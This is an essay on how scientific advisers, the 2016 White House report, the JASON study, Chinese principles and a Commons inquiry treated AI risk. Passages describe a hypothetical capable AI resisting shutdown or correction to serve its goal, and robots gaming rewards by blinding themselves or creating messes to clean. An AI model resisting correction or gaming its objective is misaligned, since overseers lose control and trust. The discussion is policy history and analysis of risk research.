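# How government advisers and United Nations bodies shaped international discussion of AI risk in the late 2010s

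## AI risk and scientific advice in the late 2010s

Between about 2015 and 2020, national governments, parliaments and United Nations bodies began asking scientists about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Some worked inside government, while others sat on temporary expert groups, answered questions from parliamentary committees, or spoke at meetings that UN staff had arranged. Their advice contributed to national strategies, international principles and, by 2025, a standing UN scientific panel on AI.

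AI risk means the possible harms of AI, from accidents and misuse of existing systems to loss of human control over much more capable ones. AI safety is the research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and remain under human control.

### What AI risk covered

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design of a machine learning system. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. If the designer rewards the robot only for cleaning, and it can clean faster by knocking over a vase, it will probably do so, because its objective gives the vase no value. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also contains electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. If the designer instead rewards the robot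 for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. The paper also covers robots that have the right goal but unsuitable training, such as one that learned to clean offices and now works on a factory floor. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the 2016 problems to cases from real use and found that current frameworks do not deal adequately with some parts of them.

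Bias is a different kind of failure. If a firm that has mostly hired men trains a program on its past hiring decisions, the program can rank women lower even though nobody instructed it to. Amodei and colleagues supported work on fairness but treated accidents as a separate class of problem. An official who asked a technical researcher about "AI safety" might therefore get a good answer that left out discrimination.

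An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its target without a person approving the strike, as a drone that hunts for tanks by itself would. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) asked whether such weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether they might start "accidental" wars, and how a particular person could remain responsible for what they did. It listed these among its short-term questions, along with questions about jobs, privacy and liability for self-driving cars.

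Their long-term questions concerned systems that did not exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a notional AI system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks; a 2016 White House report called this General AI. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The worry is that such systems could resist human control because doing so serves their goals, even if they have no hatred of anyone. For example, if engineers switched off a very capable system whose job was to run a power grid as cheaply as possible, or gave it another purpose, it could no longer keep costs down, so preventing them would serve its goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, and also to gathering resources and information, since these help with most tasks. Russell and colleagues recommended research on "corrigible" systems, which do not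 resist shutdown or correction in this way.

Existential risk, the most extreme category, is the risk of human extinction or the permanent collapse of human civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), and in a later paper, *Existential Risk*, he described the second of these outcomes as the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". Referring only to extinction would be too imprecise because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only when the universe runs down, so what matters is dying out early. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) prefer to separate extinction risk from existential risk, and they note that the broader idea rests on assumptions about which futures are desirable. This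 makes existential risk harder to advise on than the toxicity of a chemical, which a scientist can assess without first deciding what a good future looks like.

### Why governments began to ask

AI risk drew attention in the late 2010s partly because the technology had started to work. In deep learning, a program built from many layers of simple units adjusts itself to examples, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. In mid-2016, Amodei and colleagues cited rapid progress in computer vision, video games, autonomous vehicles and the board game Go. Russell and colleagues wrote that once a method moves from the laboratory into products, even a small improvement is worth a great deal of money, which draws in more investment and research.

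In a short essay titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributed humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth. His 2014 book of the same title built on this premise. He argued that if machines come to outthink people by a wide margin, much depends on the goals people gave them, and a mistake in those goals may be impossible to correct.

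The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit, then brought researchers together in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. An open letter followed, and *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), announced it on 11 January with over 70 signatories. Four days later, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, the entrepreneur Elon Musk promised $10 million in grants for the research the letter called for. More than 8,000 people later signed, and the count on the institute's site has since passed 11,000. Signatories included the founders of the AI company DeepMind, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and the leading deep learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

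The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mild. It recommends more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and its strongest line on safety is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The word "superintelligence" appears only in the second half of the longer research agenda by Russell and colleagues that accompanied the letter. The signatures are therefore good evidence that AI researchers supported safety research, but not of how many of them worried about extinction. People who later cited the letter to governments did not always distinguish between the two, and the list of names made them easy to confuse.

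In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a Go professional with 18 world titles by Google's count, by four games to one in Seoul. The World Bank's blog on digital transformation described the defeat as a shock to the Korean public that quickly turned into a debate about AI and society. South Korea's science ministry responded with a strategy for the AI industry and promised to follow it later that year with a broader plan for the effects of an automated economy. President Park Geun-hye announced about $860 million of investment by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, citing the journal *Nature*, quoted her as saying that Korea was "ironically lucky" because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI in time.

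She concluded that Korea should build more AI. The Korean case is the clearest link between the match and a government decision, and that decision was mainly industrial policy. For other governments, the argument for a link rests more on timing, since several commissioned reports or opened inquiries during 2016. The events of 2014 to 2016 seem to have made ministers want advice about AI, though it is much less clear that this included advice about losing control of it.

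### What researchers disagreed about

The scientists whom governments consulted did not agree that long-term risk deserved official attention. In 2008–09, before deep learning took off, a panel of their professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), discussed the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which a machine rapidly and repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. The panel reported "overall skepticism" about the prospect, but its members still wanted more research on what an intelligence explosion would mean and on ways to verify how complex systems behave.

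Russell and colleagues quoted that verdict but argued for taking the possibility seriously. They conceded that researchers' estimates of the chance of reaching human-like breadth "vary widely", but argued that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance was negligible, given the record of such predictions. Ernest Rutherford, for example, called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The probability need not be high to justify concern, just as people insure their homes against fire without expecting one.

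Rutherford's mistake shows that an eminent scientist can wrongly dismiss a technology. It does not show how likely AGI is, and it can be matched with confident forecasts that never came true. The insurance argument is better, but Russell and colleagues used it to justify only a "modest investment" in research. It gives a minister who accepts it a reason to fund some laboratories, but not yet a reason to regulate or to move officials from work on biased hiring software to work on superintelligence.

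The sceptics' case rested mainly on that last trade-off. Governments have limited attention, present harms have identifiable victims, and in 2016 nobody could run an experiment on an AGI. Amodei and colleagues shared some of this impatience. They wrote that talk of extreme scenarios can become needlessly speculative and imprecise, and that accidents can be discussed without it. But they expected the problems they illustrated with a cleaning robot to grow more important as AI became more capable, and at least two of the six, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the 2015 letter. A researcher could worry about the long term and still think it was the wrong subject to raise with a government. Reputation was also a concern, since some people had called the agenda of Russell and colleagues "anti-AI", a label the three "vigorously" rejected.

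### The kinds of adviser

The term "scientific adviser" covers people with very different amounts of freedom, not only experts who brief ministers.

Officials inside government know what decision is coming and when, and they can reach the person who will make it, but they cannot easily publish their disagreement with it. Outside scientists on commission write a study at a government's request. They reach their own conclusions, but the government usually sets the question. Members of an expert group draft a text together under a mandate, a written task that defines what the group may examine and recommend. They have to bargain with each other and sometimes with the officials who appointed them, so the text may not match any one member's opinion. Witnesses speak in their own names to a parliamentary committee or a diplomatic meeting. They can be as blunt as they like, but they do not write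 the report.

UN staff are unusual because they decide whom to invite and what goes on the agenda, often without supplying any scientific judgement themselves. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, a qualitative study, describes WHO staff as helping scientists agree on the state of knowledge and present it to decision-makers, and as helping decision-makers consider it and accept or reject it. Staff in that position can shape a discussion considerably without stating a view on AI.

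The influence of scientific advice is hard to trace. Scholars distinguish concrete use, where a finding directly changes a particular decision, from conceptual use, where ideas gradually affect how policymakers think. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* focuses on conceptual use, partly because it considers concrete use too difficult to demonstrate when so many factors affect any one decision. The distinction is fair to advisers whose words never appear in a law, but it also gives them an excuse, because a claim of gradual influence on people's thinking is very hard to refute.

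### What makes advice usable

Specialists in this field want advice to be policy-relevant without being policy-prescriptive. Relevant advice sets out the evidence that bears on a choice. Prescriptive advice tells the government which choice to make. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace the arrangement to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955. The committee assesses the sources and effects of radiation, and leaves safety standards to other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation for the trust the committee has kept for almost seventy years. (Velasco herself is head of AI policy at a UN office, so their approval of the UN's similar plan for AI comes partly from inside the house.)

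The line between advice and advocacy can be hard to keep in practice. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008. They ended up advocating agroecology and criticising industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to divergent economic interests and entrenched policy positions. The experts' readiness to take sides may also have made the assessment easier to reject.

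A second body of theory asks why some advice gets used while other advice, just as sound, does not. Its usual reference is an article by David Cash and others, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), and the fullest definitions stand in a working paper of the year before. There, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, proposed three tests:

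- **Credibility:** does the user think the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate?
- **Relevance:** does it bear on a choice the user actually faces, and does it arrive in time? (Their own word is salience. Later writers often say relevance.)
- **Legitimacy:** does the user think the process was fair and unbiased, and that it took account of the values and interests of the people concerned?

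They built up the tests from a simple case in which one scientist advises one decision-maker, and the only difficulty is finding out what the decision-maker needs to know. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision-maker must judge which of them to believe. If there is a second decision-maker, the two will argue about whose concerns the scientists took into account. Advice has to meet a minimum standard on all three tests at once, with every important audience. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was scientifically credible, but it addressed questions of little interest to the governments it was meant for, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries objected that it included too few scientists and perspectives from those countries.

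The tests also conflict with each other. If officials are involved early, the scientists will ask more useful questions, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the answers. Excluding officials makes the science look less political but also less relevant to the decisions they have to make. All three tests concern what people perceive. People who cannot check the science judge it by who took part and which organisations supported it, just as they judge an open letter by its famous signatories.

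*Volcano alert level systems*, a later study that applies the framework, reports that the framework was based on more than 30 case studies. Those in the working paper concern water management, farming research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. AI differs from all of these, and long-term AI risk differs even more. A forecaster who predicts a drought gains or loses credibility when the season comes. In 2016, advisers who warned about superintelligence and those who dismissed the danger had no comparable outcome to test their claims. Cash and colleagues observe that credibility is hard to establish where scientists disagree, and that opponents of a conclusion will draw attention to the disagreement. Opponents could easily have found such disagreement about long-term AI risk.

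Each channel of advice can be examined by who chooses the experts, who approves the text, and who must act on it. The choice of experts affects credibility and legitimacy from the start, and a group of company engineers will describe AI risk differently than a group of human rights lawyers will. Wording tends to soften during approval. Governments, 195 of them by the count of Velasco and colleagues, go through the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which binds them to the findings but also gives each one a chance to tone down what it dislikes. Even a clear, well-founded recommendation that every approver accepts may not specify who should act on it.

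## Scientists advising the United States and Chinese governments

When the White House took up AI in 2016, officials controlled the process. They invited the experts, wrote and approved the report, and addressed most of its recommendations to federal agencies. Outside scientists could speak at workshops and send in comments, but they did not draft the report.

### From consultation to report

In May 2016 the administration formed a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence within the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. Ed Felten, a computer scientist who was then deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the Department of Defense, the CIA, NASA and the Social Security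 Administration, but few of them did work related to superintelligence.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then co-hosted five public workshops between 24 May and 7 July, one more than it had first announced. They covered law and governance in Seattle, social good in Washington, emerging topics in Palo Alto, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and social and economic effects in New York. More than 2,000 people attended in person. The office also published a request for information in June. It had received 161 responses when the request closed on 22 July, and these were publicly available online from September.

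The resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is dated 12 October and contains 23 recommendations. The council's Committee on Technology reviewed and agreed with it. Its judgements on long-term risk are therefore those of a committee of officials, and the scientists who spoke at the workshops did not have to endorse them.

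### What the respondents advised

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems under control, selected and published passages on safety and long-term outcomes from fourteen of the responses, including two by its own staff. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* is therefore useful for seeing the range of argument, but not for estimating how many of the 161 respondents cared about either subject.

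Bostrom replied for the Future of Humanity Institute, his research centre at Oxford. He proposed four research topics that he called "shovel ready". One was how to keep a learning system behaving as intended when people can only rarely check its work. Another was how to remove a system's incentive to resist interruption, which his institute had already worked on with DeepMind. He also wanted research on systems that take their objective too literally, for example by causing problems to earn a reward for solving them. The last topic was how a system could work out what its users want without asking them, given that people are not perfectly rational.

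Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that researchers worried AI systems would pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differed from what people had meant. He tried to distinguish this concern from the Hollywood version, in which machines become conscious and rebel. His colleague Andrew Critch thought machine learning researchers lacked a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways their own systems could fail. People in computer security acquire this habit because they have human opponents. Machine learning researchers can often work faster by building something and seeing what happens, which Critch accepted for the systems of 2016 but not for a superintelligent one.

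The professional societies took a different view. Stephen Smith, for the AAAI, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI as Bostrom's book described it. He thought successes at Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* had misled people into believing that AI already had general, human-level intelligence. Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), objected to media attention to "celebrity non-experts". He wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. He also disliked exaggerated optimism, because people who overrate AI may use it carelessly, and later disappointment could lead to a backlash against research.

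Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote more bluntly that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce claimed that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient. Day's objection does not rebut Soares's argument, which requires only a capable system with a badly chosen goal.

The two camps made much more similar requests of the government than their language suggests. Smith called safety research urgent, wanted a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. Soares recommended against broad regulation. He wanted technical research, and incentives for AI designers to cooperate across companies and countries instead of racing each other.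 The sceptical society was therefore more willing to restrict AI than the institute that worried about superintelligence. Manuel Beltran, an engineer at Boeing, sounded gloomier than either and wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

Soares also agreed with most other respondents on regulation. According to the council's summary, they generally thought that broad rules for AI research or practice would be unwise at that time, and that agencies should adapt existing rules as needed. Neither Bostrom's institute nor MIRI had asked for a law on advanced AI, so the White House was not rejecting their advice when it declined to propose one.

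### The safety workshop

The Pittsburgh workshop of 28 June was technical safety researchers' best opportunity to be heard. Amodei spoke there, in the same month that he and his colleagues published the preprint "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which dealt with accidents. The White House report came out about four months later, in October, and reproduced five of the paper's problems almost in full, including the cleaning robot example. Google and its research laboratory X had also recommended the paper in their written responses, which probably helped get it included.

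Experts at the workshops told officials that concern about safety and control was one of the main barriers to using AI. A system that works in the "closed world" of the laboratory will encounter situations outside it that its designers did not foresee. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that because AI programs were so opaque, the best protection was to list many possible bad outcomes and build a test for each. To show why extensive testing was needed, the National Science and Technology Council cited a photo-captioning program that had done well on average in testing but labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla".

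Moore's method would probably have caught that error if someone had put it on the list. It works less well against failures nobody has imagined, which was Critch's complaint. Telling a cleaning robot everything it must not disturb is difficult for the same reason.

The officials drew mainly on the history of engineering. Fields such as bridge-building and aviation had moved from a craft stage, based on intuition and trial and error, to a mature stage with settled theory and trained professionals, but AI had not. The officials recommended that AI professionals, safety professionals and their professional societies work together towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". Both the AAAI and MIRI could support this recommendation, but it did not give any agency a task, budget or deadline.

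### The judgement on general AI

The Committee on Technology devoted four paragraphs to long-term risk. It described the intelligence explosion and a "dystopian vision" in which people lose control of their future or die out, then the more positive view, held by "many researchers", of AI systems as helpers and teammates. It concluded that the long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", though it allowed that prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence.

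In the covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad, human-level intelligence within 20 years. In the main text, the committee agreed with what it described as the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was "at least decades" away.

Evidence elsewhere in the report supports much less confidence. One footnote gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away. The chapter on monitoring cites Bostrom and Vincent Müller's survey of AI researchers, in which half of the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that human-level AI is very unlikely by 2036. Bostrom was hardly neutral, and the officials called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain". They were entitled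 to discount it, but they did not explain why the private-sector consensus deserved more trust.

They also cited a review of technology forecasts from the previous 50 years, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead rarely did better than a coin flip. A separate review of 95 predictions about AI found that most expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years, regardless of when they were made. These findings are a fair reason to distrust both announcements that AGI is near and confident forecasts that it is far away.

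President Barack Obama said much the same in an interview with *Wired* magazine that autumn. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it came over three or five decades, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

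Officials asked researchers which milestones would show that general AI was near, and received three kinds of answer. Some researchers would look for a single system that handled broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others would look for one method that replaced several separate ones. The rest named particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one task to another. In the report, the council asked industry to keep the government informed, including about milestones that companies expected to reach soon. It also told its subcommittee to watch for milestones and report to senior officials, but did not say what anyone should do when one was reached.

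### Are the right policies the same either way?

The committee's main argument was that the government did not need to settle the dispute over superintelligence, because the policies it should adopt in the "near-to-medium term" were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. If they were justified, the government would need people, methods and institutions that could deal with dangerous AI. The best way to build these was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and to fund some research on longer-term ones. If the fears were not justified, the government should still do all this because the present problems were real.

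This was a largely accurate description of the advice the White House had received. Bostrom and the AAAI both wanted research funded. The argument also let a committee drawn from agencies with very different concerns adopt a common position.

It fails for measures whose value depends on how capable AI may become. The clearest example is a duty to report large training runs, the long computations that adjust a model to its data. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to notify the government of runs that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations; President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a duty makes little sense if the only problems are biased hiring software and faulty medical programs, because small models below the threshold can cause both. But if a very capable system might escape human control, the government needs to know about it before it is finished,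 and the amount of computation is one of the few things anybody can measure in advance. Officials who don't believe in loss of control can still support the duty because they fear misuse, for example in cyberattacks, but that fear is also about what more powerful systems could do.

In 2016, the officials noted that progress would become harder to monitor if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. They asked companies to keep the government updated. Voluntary reporting is adequate when little is at stake, but it is weakest when a company has a commercial reason to keep quiet, as in the situation the officials described.

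The two cases also differ in whether faster research is desirable. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". The council recommended a steady increase in research spending. Faster progress is mostly good if the long-term fears are groundless, but if they are justified, it leaves less time to solve the control problem unless safety research speeds up at least as much. Likewise, Soares's request to discourage races between developers matters a great deal if the winner might lose control of its product, but otherwise it looks like a request for less competition.

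Whether these differences can wait depends on when AGI might arrive. The argument therefore relies on a forecast, although part of its appeal was that it seemed not to. The committee had limited its claim to the near and medium term, and a government with decades to prepare could build up expertise first and consider reporting duties later. If AGI might arrive within 15 years, the measures that only one side supports need attention much sooner.

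A later version drops the claim that the policies coincide. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, written after the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, recommends that policymakers still understand existential risk but spend most of their time on more urgent risks, because their resources are limited. This position is easier to defend because it takes into account that attention to one kind of risk leaves less for the other.

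### One paragraph in the research plan

*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), a companion document from the National Science and Technology Council, took the long-term questions more literally. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of the intelligence agencies' advanced research body, chaired the separate task force that wrote it. The plan set out seven strategies for federally funded research. The fourth was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, and the section on it ends with a paragraph on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment".

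That paragraph begins with the possibility that AI systems will become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself. It then calls for research on monitors that check whether a system still behaves as its designers intended, ways of confining a system while people evaluate it, methods for inferring what users want, and values that provably survive a system's changes to itself. Two of Bostrom's topics are recognisable here, value learning and, more loosely, oversight. The task force also cited Amodei and colleagues, Russell and colleagues, and a survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk, and it quoted the 2015 open letter in its chapter on ethics.

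This is the most direct sign of the long-term researchers' influence in an official American text of the period. It had little practical effect because the plan set priorities across the government but left each agency to pursue its own mission with its own budget. The covering letter states that the plan does not define research agendas for the agencies, so an agency could ignore the paragraph on self-improving software without departing from the plan.

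Readers on both sides of the dispute were pleased with the main report. MIRI called it "very promising" and picked out the commitment to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. Alan Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, praised it for the opposite reason. Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, thought it "wisely ignores" the singularity, meaning the moment when machines overtake people, and that it brought "a note of sanity" to an over-excited debate. (It does not quite ignore the subject, but he had understood the policy conclusion correctly.)

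Bundy criticized the officials for saying little about present concerns, such as the personal data that companies like Facebook and Google collect, or how a doctor could take responsibility for a diagnosis that no program can explain. They left autonomous weapons and the loss of jobs largely to later work. Their report set superintelligence aside, but Bundy found that it still often left present harms for others to address, which one would not expect if attention to superintelligence had been crowding those harms out.

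### The JASON study for the Pentagon

JASON is an independent and traditionally secretive group of scientists that advises the US government, mostly on sensitive questions. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsored its study of AI, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, which JASON delivered in January 2017. The group's task was to recommend where the Department of Defense should invest, not to assess whether AI endangered humanity, and the passage that made the news was a side remark.

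JASON reported that most computer scientists considered the claimed existential threats from AI "at best uninformed". Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* gives the reasons. The threats, such as those Elon Musk warned of, did not fit the directions in which AI was advancing fastest. They came from predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which JASON described as a small research area whose fame was out of proportion to its size or success. Recent victories such as AlphaGo's came from deep learning, and JASON did not consider them breakthroughs in general intelligence. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* quotes JASON's conclusion that there were "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

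JASON also thought the word "autonomy" was confusing people. It can mean the freedom to set one's own goals, as a person does, or it can mean following complicated rules in response to sensor readings, which is closer to "automatic". Existing weapons were autonomous only in the second sense. According to Steven Aftergood, who first reported the study for the Federation of American Scientists, the group said these weapons were "not even a small step" towards the first. It suggested that the Pentagon's use of the term "autonomous weapons" might be adding to the public's confusion.

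JASON's argument is a good answer to people who associate drones with a robot uprising, but it has a gap as an answer to Russell or Amodei. JASON reasoned that fears about AGI were remote because AGI research was small and slow. That follows only if AGI would have to come from the few people who call their work AGI research. It could also come from mainstream deep learning as the methods improved, and JASON thought that part of the field was moving fastest. JASON itself remarked that AI's successes kept shifting the boundary between existing AI and hoped-for AGI.

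The evidence for JASON's study was also narrow by design. The briefings were unclassified and came largely from academics, and JASON looked at basic research, without any briefing on the Pentagon's development programmes. That evidence was reasonable for a study of where to put research money but weaker support for a judgement about humanity's prospects, which JASON was careful to present as the opinion of most computer scientists. Motherboard went further than JASON did when it reported in a headline that the scientists had told the Pentagon AI "won't threaten humanity".

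JASON was concerned about accidents. It found that current AI work had not systematically addressed the "ilities", an engineering term for qualities such as reliability, maintainability and "attackability". It called deep networks "almost unknowably intricate" and said people had little intuition for how they would fail. JASON thought this could hinder military use, particularly in lethal systems, and recommended that the Pentagon help build a discipline of AI engineering. It described the stages of such a discipline in terms taken from the software engineer Mary Shaw, as the White House had three months earlier. It advised that the Pentagon's AGI portfolio "should be modest", but that research on AI that assists people deserved significant support.

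A Pentagon spokesperson said that the department reads and carefully considers all of JASON's recommendations. Aftergood told Motherboard that the group's reports are "purely advisory" but often influential, and give officials a "reality check". Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was one of the best-known campaigners on long-term risk, agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. He called autonomous weapons the crucial issue and wanted a treaty against them.

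### The 2016 forecast ten years later

The White House's 20-year forecast runs until October 2036, and its forecast of "decades" runs at least as long, so neither has been proved wrong yet. But the account of AI that made them seem likely to hold has failed. The officials saw "a broad chasm" between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and general AI. They thought each application needed its own methods, and that nobody could extend a narrow solution to produce broadly applicable intelligent behaviour. By 2026 a single language model could hold a conversation, translate, write computer programs and work on advanced mathematics. Such models developed from deep learning, which JASON had contrasted with AGI.

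The milestones that researchers gave the National Science and Technology Council are a better test than any later definition of AGI. Their example of transfer learning was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish, then uses that knowledge to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models now do this routinely. Methods have also become much more unified, since closely related networks now handle text, images and sound, which once needed separate techniques. No robot has yet met the milestone of doing all of a household's routine cleaning as well as a person.

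Two of the three kinds of warning sign have therefore appeared, at least in large part, within ten years. Obama had expected people to see general intelligence coming over several decades and have time to respond. They did see much of it coming, but the 2016 plan included no actions to take when the signs appeared.

It is still unclear whether AGI, which the council defined as a system that matches people at every kind of cognitive task, will exist by 2036. Present systems are much better at some tasks than others, and expert forecasts in 2026 range from a few years to several decades. "Very unlikely" now looks too strong for the time that remains. The arrival of more capable systems does not by itself confirm the fears of extinction, because it does not establish that people will lose control of those systems. Those who called the fears uninformed in 2017 were wrong about where general abilities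 would come from, but they may still be right about the danger.

The US government now receives a wider range of advice. TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* covered a report that the government had commissioned. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) of the research organisation RAND asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if, within a few years, a company announced a model equal to a million top programmers. He offered this as a scenario and did not predict a date, but he treated AGI as a matter for current defence planning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) records a forum on the same subject that the federation and the Future of Life Institute held in the US Capitol in September 2025.

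In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected a warning of extinction from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Michael thought it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", and that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. Unlike JASON, which had relied on the state of the research, Michael based his view on who could manage the risk, so his reasons did not depend on how near AGI was.

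### Advice to the Chinese leadership

On 31 October 2018 Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured on AI at a closed study session of the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership body of about 25 people. The official account records that he explained the subject and made suggestions, but not what he suggested. It covers the conclusions of the party's leader, Xi Jinping, at length. Xi wanted China to lead in AI and use it throughout the economy. He also called for work to assess and prevent its potential risks, so that AI would stay safe, reliable and controllable. The session is good evidence that Gao had access to China's leaders, but very weak evidence that he influenced them, because nobody outside the room can tell how much of Xi's position came from him.

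Chinese research institutions issued the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led the work, with Peking University, Tsinghua University, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. The principles name AGI and superintelligence and call for continuing research into their potential risks. They also urge developers to avoid a malicious race. The White House report had also named superintelligence, but mainly to explain why it should not drive policy.

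About three weeks later, on 17 June, a national expert committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight governance principles. The committee's chair was Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua. Most of the principles concern familiar matters such as fairness, privacy and shared responsibility, and one is that AI should be safe and controllable. In the last, on "agile governance", the committee called for continuing research and foresight on the risks of more advanced AI in the future, without mentioning AGI or superintelligence.

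The second text had closer ties to the government because a ministry had appointed the group that wrote it, though it was a set of principles, not a law. The Beijing academy also had government support, but its text did not commit any ministry. The two groups had different mandates, and the dates alone cannot show that anyone removed the earlier text's stronger terms from the later one. Both texts called for research into the risks of future systems, as the American research plan had done in 2016, but neither named an office to fund it.

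## Evidence given to parliaments and open consultations

Parliamentary committees publish most of the evidence they receive, so anyone can compare what an adviser asked for with what the committee recommended, although showing that the adviser caused the parts that match is much harder. Outsiders can't make this comparison for Gao Wen's suggestions to the Politburo, because only the people in the room know what he suggested.

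### The Commons inquiry of 2016

A committee starts a call for evidence by publishing its questions. Anyone may answer in writing, as they could with the White House's request for information. The committee then questions a few people in public and agrees on a report. The government replies to the report but can reject any of its recommendations.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) came out of an inquiry that MPs opened in March of that year. They had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and it could not produce one. The inquiry invited submissions on jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and "social, legal and ethical issues", and concerns about losing control of AI had to be submitted under the last of these.

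The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee received 67 submissions, including ones from Google DeepMind, the arms company BAE Systems, the Law Society and a group of 61 primary school children, who most wanted robots to help disabled people move and walk. The committee questioned 12 witnesses at two hearings and visited DeepMind. According to its *Oral evidence* (2016), the six witnesses at the first hearing had all sent written evidence or came from organisations that had. One was Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which had submitted evidence jointly with CSER, the Future of Life Institute and a smaller group, the Global Priorities Project.

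On 13 September five members went through the chair's draft paragraph by paragraph and agreed to all of it. The report came out on 12 October, which is also the date on the White House report.

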